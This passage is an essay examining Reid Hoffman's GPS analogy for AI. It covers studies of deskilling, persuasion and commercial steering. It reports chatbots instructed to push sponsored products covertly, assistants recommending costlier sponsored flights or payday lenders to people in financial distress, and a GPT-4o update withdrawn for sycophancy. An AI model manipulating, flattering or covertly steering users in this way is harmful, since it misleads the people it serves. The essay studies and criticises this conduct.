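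All of these people were learning something new, but a study of Polish doctors suggests that experienced professionals can lose a skill they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced a system that points out suspicious growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed, but a drop of that size in a skill that prevents cancer deserves a randomised trial.

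### Whether people will use AI the demanding way

These results give Hoffman a good reply. If the outcome depends on how people use AI and how companies design it, teaching better habits and building better tutors makes more sense than keeping AI away from people. Werd I/O's *The map-reduce is not the territory* draws the same distinction for satellite navigation, which some drivers follow without question and others treat as advice.

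But the demanding way takes more effort, and people often use AI to save it. Fan reports that Anthropic classed about 47 per cent of some 570,000 student conversations as direct, meaning the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. This doesn't show that those students learned nothing, since some may have been formatting a bibliography. Sarkar (2025) describes a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, particularly if they trusted the AI and doubted themselves. Self-reports are weak evidence about thinking, but the pattern fits Hoffman and Beato's prediction that people will hand over more decisions as the models improve.

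Outside pressure may matter as much as good intentions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete and where nothing stops them from using AI. Signs of AI-reliant practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of elite contests. The paper's explanation is that these contests forbid AI, so qualifying for them filters out people who let it do their practising. The study is observational, and elite programmers differ from other users in many ways. Still, people who expect to work without AI on a fixed date have a reason to keep learning that most office workers don't have.

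### From steering to commissioning

AI agents make this harder because they leave the user less to engage with. Carrigan's *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* quotes a 2026 account by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tests and writes about new AI models. Mollick asked Anthropic's model Fable to make a map, and it made hundreds of small decisions on its own. He couldn't see how it made them, and he thought a full record would have been too long to be worth following. He could still ask for changes at the end. "I no longer steer; I commission," he wrote, comparing himself to a client who approves a studio's finished work without ever visiting the floor.

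The GPS analogy fits Mollick's use of AI badly, because he is less like a driver than someone ordering a delivery. That can be a good way to exercise agency, as when people hire an architect and get a house they could never have built. Mollick found the results in many ways miraculous. Carrigan goes too far when he says that sustained agency over the newest models is not possible in the way it was in 2025, since a client can set conditions in advance and reject the work.

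Rejecting an agent's work for good reasons takes knowledge. A homeowner can rely on a building inspector, but someone who has an agent produce software or a financial plan may have nobody else to check it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chatbots do, because users no longer have to think through what to ask. This is a prediction, since they tested only a chatbot, but the largest gap in their quiz was in finding errors, which people must do when they check an agent's work.

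An AI agent that stopped for approval at every choice would be useless, so designers have to decide which few choices to bring to the user. Someone asking for a retirement plan would presumably rather be consulted about the assumed age of death than about the document's font.

### Whether the lost skills are worth keeping

People have always given up skills when better tools came along. Most drivers, for example, couldn't harness a horse. Hoffman is aware that this has drawbacks. In *Impromptu*, his 2023 book written with GPT-4, he suggests to the model that even stone tools must have had them, and it answers that people who relied on tools may have lost some physical abilities. Requarth also anticipates the argument that losing skills to tools is nothing new. He notes that accountants moved from calculation to strategy when software took over the sums, and says that whether this "worked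 out" depends on what you measure.

A better test is whether the new skill depends on the old one. An accountant can plan a company's taxes without being quick at long division, but a programmer who supervises an AI still has to be able to read code, at least until the AI's work is reliable enough not to need checking. Fan adds that when earlier machines took over routine mental work, schools could teach harder things, but that students now hand over much of the harder work too. In Anthropic's data, the tasks students delegated most were creating and analysing.

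Socrates made the same complaint about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, he tells of an Egyptian king who refuses the gift of letters because people will rely on written words and stop exercising their memories. The king was probably right about memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get it back, which is a good reason not to treat every lost skill as a disaster. Still, this is only one example, and people who defend a new technology usually pick cases that turned out well. Writing also leaves people to work out what to say, whereas an LLM will do that for them if asked.

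The king's second, less quoted worry was that readers would seem wise without being so. There is some evidence of this with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it, and their scores with help consistently overstated what they could do alone. Someone who mistakes the assisted score for their own ability has less reason to practise. Participants who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though the weaker solvers may have been the ones who asked.

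In his 2023 article, Hoffman also called AI our cognitive "mobile scaffolding", after the kind Brunelleschi invented to build the dome of Florence's cathedral. Scaffolding is a better analogy than GPS for a tutor that gives hints, because builders remove it once the dome can stand without it, while a driver can keep using GPS indefinitely.

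## Whether an AI guide can steer its users

To make good use of directions, a driver needs both skill and an app that serves the driver's interests. Hoffman's left-turn example assumes the app does. The freedom to go straight on protects the driver against the app's mistakes if the app is designed to reach the address the driver typed, but if the app's owner has another aim, it protects only the drivers who can tell that this is so. The others keep their negative liberty, since nobody forces them to turn, but they are following a route that suits someone else.

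In 2015, Hoffman warned in *Driving in the Networked Age* that advertisers might pay the makers of driverless cars to take passengers past their businesses, and that passengers with preferred status might get the faster streets while others sat in traffic. He didn't object to every such deal. A passenger might accept a slower route for a lower fare, or ride free in a "marketing vehicle" in return for watching a promotional video. But he wanted companies to be open about how their cars chose routes, and he proposed public rules for the software so that no company could "simply make up their own rules". This sensibly distinguishes passengers who agree to a detour from those who are never told about it.

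Ben Werdmuller makes a similar point about navigation apps in his Werd I/O essay. He repeats a story, untrue as far as he knows, that Google Maps sent drivers heading south from San Francisco down Route 101, which he considers a terrible road, to keep the more pleasant Interstate 280 clear for Google's staff. It bothers him that Google could have done this without anyone realising, because the app is a black box. He probably overstates how easily Google could have hidden it. Thousands of people know both roads, and anyone can run a rival app on the same journey and compare arrival times. These checks might miss a bias of two minutes but would catch one of twenty. An AI assistant's advice about mortgages is harder to check because there is no arrival time to compare.

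Reviewers of *Superagency* have criticized its treatment of history more than its metaphors. The People Matters reviewer objects that the book avoids any meaningful discussion of how social media platforms manipulated people's psychology for profit, and asks whether we are "mistaking convenience for empowerment". The reviewer is discussing the whole book and doesn't mention GPS, but the question applies well to the GPS analogy. Social media users can ignore any post and close the app at any time, much as a driver can ignore the GPS's directions. In Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*, a republished episode of the podcast Hoffman hosts with Aria Finger, Finger describes switching from a Twitter feed she had chosen to one the company's software picked for her. She enjoys the new feed and finds it very hard to stop, even though she considers herself disciplined.

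The book review magazine Kirkus accuses Hoffman and Beato of making oversimplified comparisons in *Superagency*. Its example is their comparison of AI regulation with laws against robbery, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to the GPS chapter.

### Freedom that depends on someone's goodwill

What philosophers call republican freedom can explain what is wrong with a guide that could mislead you but hasn't, which Berlin's negative liberty can't. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a book chapter about algorithms, illustrates it with a woman whose country lets her vote only if her husband agrees. He does agree, so nobody interferes with her, but only because he happens to be kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit says freedom requires interference to be "robustly" absent, which here means that she could vote whether her husband was friendly or hostile.

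Someone who relies on ChatGPT is in a much milder version of her position. OpenAI may provide excellent, impartial advice today, but it can change the model or its instructions whenever it likes, and most users would not know. On the republican view, this dependence already makes them less free, even if OpenAI never abuses it. Hoffman's answer to Berlin, that the tool can't hold you to a goal, doesn't meet this objection, because OpenAI's power is over the advice. GPS users also depend on the goodwill of the US military, which could deny them the signal.

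Taken strictly, the republican view implies that newspaper readers and patients are unfree, because a newspaper's owner can change its slant and a doctor can give bad advice. We don't usually call them unfree, since something besides goodwill restrains the owner and the doctor. Readers can buy another paper, and doctors owe their patients legal duties. ChatGPT's users can also leave, but an assistant that remembers two years of conversations is harder to replace than a newspaper. The republican objection is therefore strongest where leaving is difficult and no law governs the advice.

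The chapter also criticises Pettit's view for ignoring how people come to make their choices. A person whom nobody dominates may still not be fully free if someone has exploited their fears, habits or limited attention. How much this matters for AI depends partly on how well chatbots can change people's minds.

### Persuasion in politics and shopping

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked to one of 19 LLMs for about nine minutes on average, and then rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for a given side on one of 707 issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than in a control group. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised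 this to 10.6 points. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

Personal information about the participants added less than half a point to the models' persuasive effect, which should calm some fears about AI that tailors its arguments to each person. The models persuaded mainly by supplying information, and changing your mind because of new information is normally a sign of good judgment. But the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people would check.

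That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one of the same size, and the two differed only in the training OpenAI had added afterwards. So a company can change how persuasive its assistant is without changing anything a user would see. The experiments show what an owner could do with an assistant, but they don't show how assistants answer ordinary questions about politics, because all of these models were told to persuade.

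Commercial steering can be much stronger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored".

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
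| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Even when the chatbot had no instruction to hide that it was pushing sponsored books, fewer than a quarter of the people it was pushing them on reported any bias. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people bought. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people in the persuasion groups kept their book about as often as the others. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points.

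The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably about as good as the rest. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice, but not that it left anyone with a worse book. People may also be more careful with a bigger decision, such as choosing a pension, than with an e-book. But a real sponsor has more reason to pay for persuasion when its product is more expensive or worse than competing products.

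A better notice might do more than a "Sponsored" label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot with different notices. Without a notice, the chatbot moved their support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no meaningful difference (13.1 points), which isn't surprising, since 98 or 99 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. A notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, cut the shift to 6.3 points.

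This matters for the law because, since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which most users already know. A notice about the chatbot's purpose would give them new information, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it depends on what the operator chooses to report, so they argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit. They also warn that people may stop paying attention to the notices after seeing them many times.

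### Flattery without a sponsor

An assistant can mislead people even if nobody has paid for it to do so. LLMs tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call "sycophancy". In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

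This is an awkward case for Hoffman's argument, because users' own reactions had helped make the model flatter them. An assistant that gives people whatever they rate highly isn't necessarily helping them reach their goals, just as a navigation app wouldn't help drivers by approving of their wrong turns. Hoffman could fairly answer that users noticed and OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, which is how he thinks public release should work. But people noticed because the flattery was absurd, and it would be much harder to catch an assistant that was only slightly too encouraging about a business plan.

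### Good design and the incentives behind it

Hoffman's main reply is that companies can design assistants to serve people. In *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience* (Liedtke, 2025), he was asked about users who treat AI as a close friend and become isolated, and he agreed that some would. He then said that if you tell Inflection's assistant, Pi, that it is your best friend, it answers that it is your AI companion and asks whether you have seen any of your friends recently. A company that only wanted to keep people chatting would not design it that way. Pi shows that an assistant can be designed to serve its users, though they still depend on the company to keep that design.

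Hoffman discussed that problem with Aza Raskin, who invented infinite scroll, the feature that keeps a social media feed from ending. Seeing what companies did with it taught Raskin that "incentives eat intentions". Hoffman agreed but specified that this happens at scale, and he accepted that time matters too. Raskin, who has been an expert witness in lawsuits against OpenAI, blamed some of ChatGPT's worst answers on a business model that rewards engagement. Hoffman replied that he didn't think OpenAI had such a model "yet". Raskin said that more users still raise the company's valuation, and Hoffman conceded that they do.

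Raskin and Hoffman agreed more than one might expect about remedies. Raskin wants the law to treat powerful technology like a doctor or lawyer, with a duty to act in the client's best interests. Hoffman didn't take up that proposal, but according to the Center for Humane Technology transcript, he would require large technology companies to give audited answers to a fixed set of questions, some publicly and others confidentially to the government. This would partly meet the republican objection, since users would no longer have to rely entirely on a company's good character.

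OpenAI soon had a stronger commercial reason to keep people using ChatGPT. It announced plans for advertising in January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. By the end of August, the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT then had over 1.2 billion weekly users.

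According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid tier see labelled ads, separate from the answer. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Advertisers don't see the chats, and OpenAI keeps ads away from health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI promises that ads never influence the answers, and it says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

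If OpenAI keeps that promise, its ads are much less worrying than the chatbot that sold 61 per cent of shoppers a sponsored book. They are closer to the version that merely showed sponsored books first, which had little effect. But OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also said that users might soon be able to question an ad directly before deciding whether to buy, which would be much closer to the persuasive chatbot. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* adds that users can't check whether OpenAI keeps its promise about answers, because they can't see the training that might have biased an answer towards a product.

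### Asking for a different route

Hoffman also replies that users can redirect an LLM with a new instruction, and there is surprisingly good evidence for this. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told LLMs to act as booking assistants for a travel site with sponsoring airlines, then sent them simulated customers who wanted to fly to Mumbai. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and an alternative on a similar schedule cost $500 to $700. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1 per cent.

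So a user who suspects a bias can sometimes overcome it with a one-sentence request, but only if the user thinks to ask and the table includes the better option. In another test, Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, and the same ten models did so in 95.8 per cent of conversations with a person in financial distress. A table that lists only payday lenders would not help someone who needs to hear about an alternative to a payday loan.

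Suppose someone asks an assistant for a quiet dishwasher under $700, and it recommends one, describing it as quiet, well reviewed and narrow enough for a small kitchen. If the manufacturer has only bought a labelled ad below the answer, the buyer can ignore it as they would a billboard. If the manufacturer has paid for the recommendation itself, a "Sponsored" label would reveal the payment, but many buyers would probably take the advice anyway, because the reasons sound just as good. A notice that the assistant had instructions to praise this machine would probably make them more careful, but they still wouldn't know which quieter machine the assistant had left out.

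There might also be no payment to disclose. The assistant's owner could earn commission from certain shops and train the model using data on which answers led to sales, so that it came to favour those shops' machines without any instruction. Or the manufacturer's marketing might fill the web pages that the assistant reads.

Asking a second assistant would help in all of these cases. If it suggests another dishwasher with a lower noise rating, the buyer knows what to look up. This works less well if the same manufacturer pays the companies behind both assistants or has filled the web with its marketing. Competition may not drive out the biased assistant either, because customers have to notice bad advice before they can leave over it. In the book experiment, people were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot than with the search engine, including the versions that favored the sponsor.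 Someone whose new dishwasher is slightly too loud has little reason to suspect the assistant and may well use it again.
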